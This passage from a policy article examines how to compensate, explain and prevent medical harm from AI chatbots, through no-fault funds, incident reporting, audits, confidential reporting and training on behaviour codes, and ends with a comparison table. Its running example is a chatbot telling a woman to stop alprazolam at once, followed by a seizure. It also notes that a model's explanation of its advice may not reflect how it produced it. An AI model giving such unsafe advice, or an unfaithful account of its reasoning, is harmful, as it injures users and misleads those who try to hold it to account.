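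Such a fund would suit the woman taking alprazolam. Her $80,000 claim is too small for most lawyers, but the medical cause of her seizure is well established. The table could presume causation if a chat log contained advice to stop the drug at once and the seizure followed within, say, two weeks. Suicide would be much harder to include. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much chatbots raise the risk, so the fund would pay for many deaths that chatbots did not cause if the presumption were generous, and exclude families with good evidence if it were strict.

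Companies might demand protection from lawsuits in return for paying a levy. Vaccine makers received such protection, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 bars claims over a vaccine's design. If every chatbot company paid the same levy per user and none could be sued, a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. The government could raise the levy for companies with more claims, as insurers charge more to employers whose workers are often injured.

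Even then, nobody would have to explain what went wrong. New Zealand's public scheme has compensated injuries without proof of fault since 1974, and patients there generally can't sue doctors for compensation. But they can complain to an independent commissioner, who can investigate and publish the findings.

### Incident reports, audits and chat logs

Hospitals review unexpected deaths, and a medical board can demand a doctor's notes. For chatbots, DeVerna and colleagues propose a reporting system like the one for drug side effects. If 40 people in different states had seizures after similar advice, each doctor would see only one case, but the combined reports could reveal a fault in the model. If users had a right to their own chat logs, they could also show a harmful exchange to a doctor. Companies would disclose which exchanges they had flagged internally.

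The researchers don't expect companies to report their own failures willingly, so they also propose giving independent researchers access to chatbots in use. They warn that a legal right to this access may not be enough. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but compliance has fallen well short of the law. Audits have a similar weakness if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

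A company may also fear that an honest report will become evidence against it. Aviation offers one solution. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. A 2005 law keeps hospitals' safety analyses out of most lawsuits but doesn't protect the patient's medical records. Congress could make the same distinction for chatbots by shielding a company's analysis of a failure but not the chat log.

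### Training the model to follow professional norms

A company can also train its model to behave as a good professional would. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave and use them in training. Such training is the nearest substitute for a doctor's conscience, and it can prevent more harm than any licensing board. For example, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in conversations about self-harm.

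But training leaves an injured person with nobody to hold to account. She can ask the model why it told her to stop taking her pills, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the advice.

A published code could still help her indirectly. Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will refer anyone who wants to stop a sedative to a doctor, but its own tests show that the chatbot often doesn't. A state could sue the company for deception, and the woman's lawyer could use the code as evidence of what the company considered reasonable. Companies may keep their codes vague to avoid such lawsuits.

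### Comparing the proposals

The table compares how much each proposal would contribute if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Prevention | Compensation | Explanation | Removal from practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a defined task | Testing and limits before use | None by itself | Reports to the regulator | Yes, in whole or for one task |
| FDA approval | Review before sale | None; can block some lawsuits | Mostly to the FDA | Yes |
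| Named professional or executive | Only if the person has real control | Little | Yes, from that person | The person, not the model |
| Duty of loyalty | Discourages exploiting users | Only if users can sue | In court | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Some, if careless companies pay more | Yes, if the company is liable | No | Indirectly, if insurers refuse cover |
| No-fault fund | Little, unless the levy reflects risk | Yes, even without fault | Little | No |
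| Reports, audits and logs | Yes, if someone acts on them | Evidence for claims | Yes | Evidence for a regulator |
| Training in professional norms | Yes, for every user | No | No | No |

A fund could compensate the woman taking alprazolam for her shoulder injury and lost wages, but she would need access to her chat log to prove what the chatbot told her. The chatbot could still give the next user the same advice, so a regulator would also need the power to make the company prevent it.
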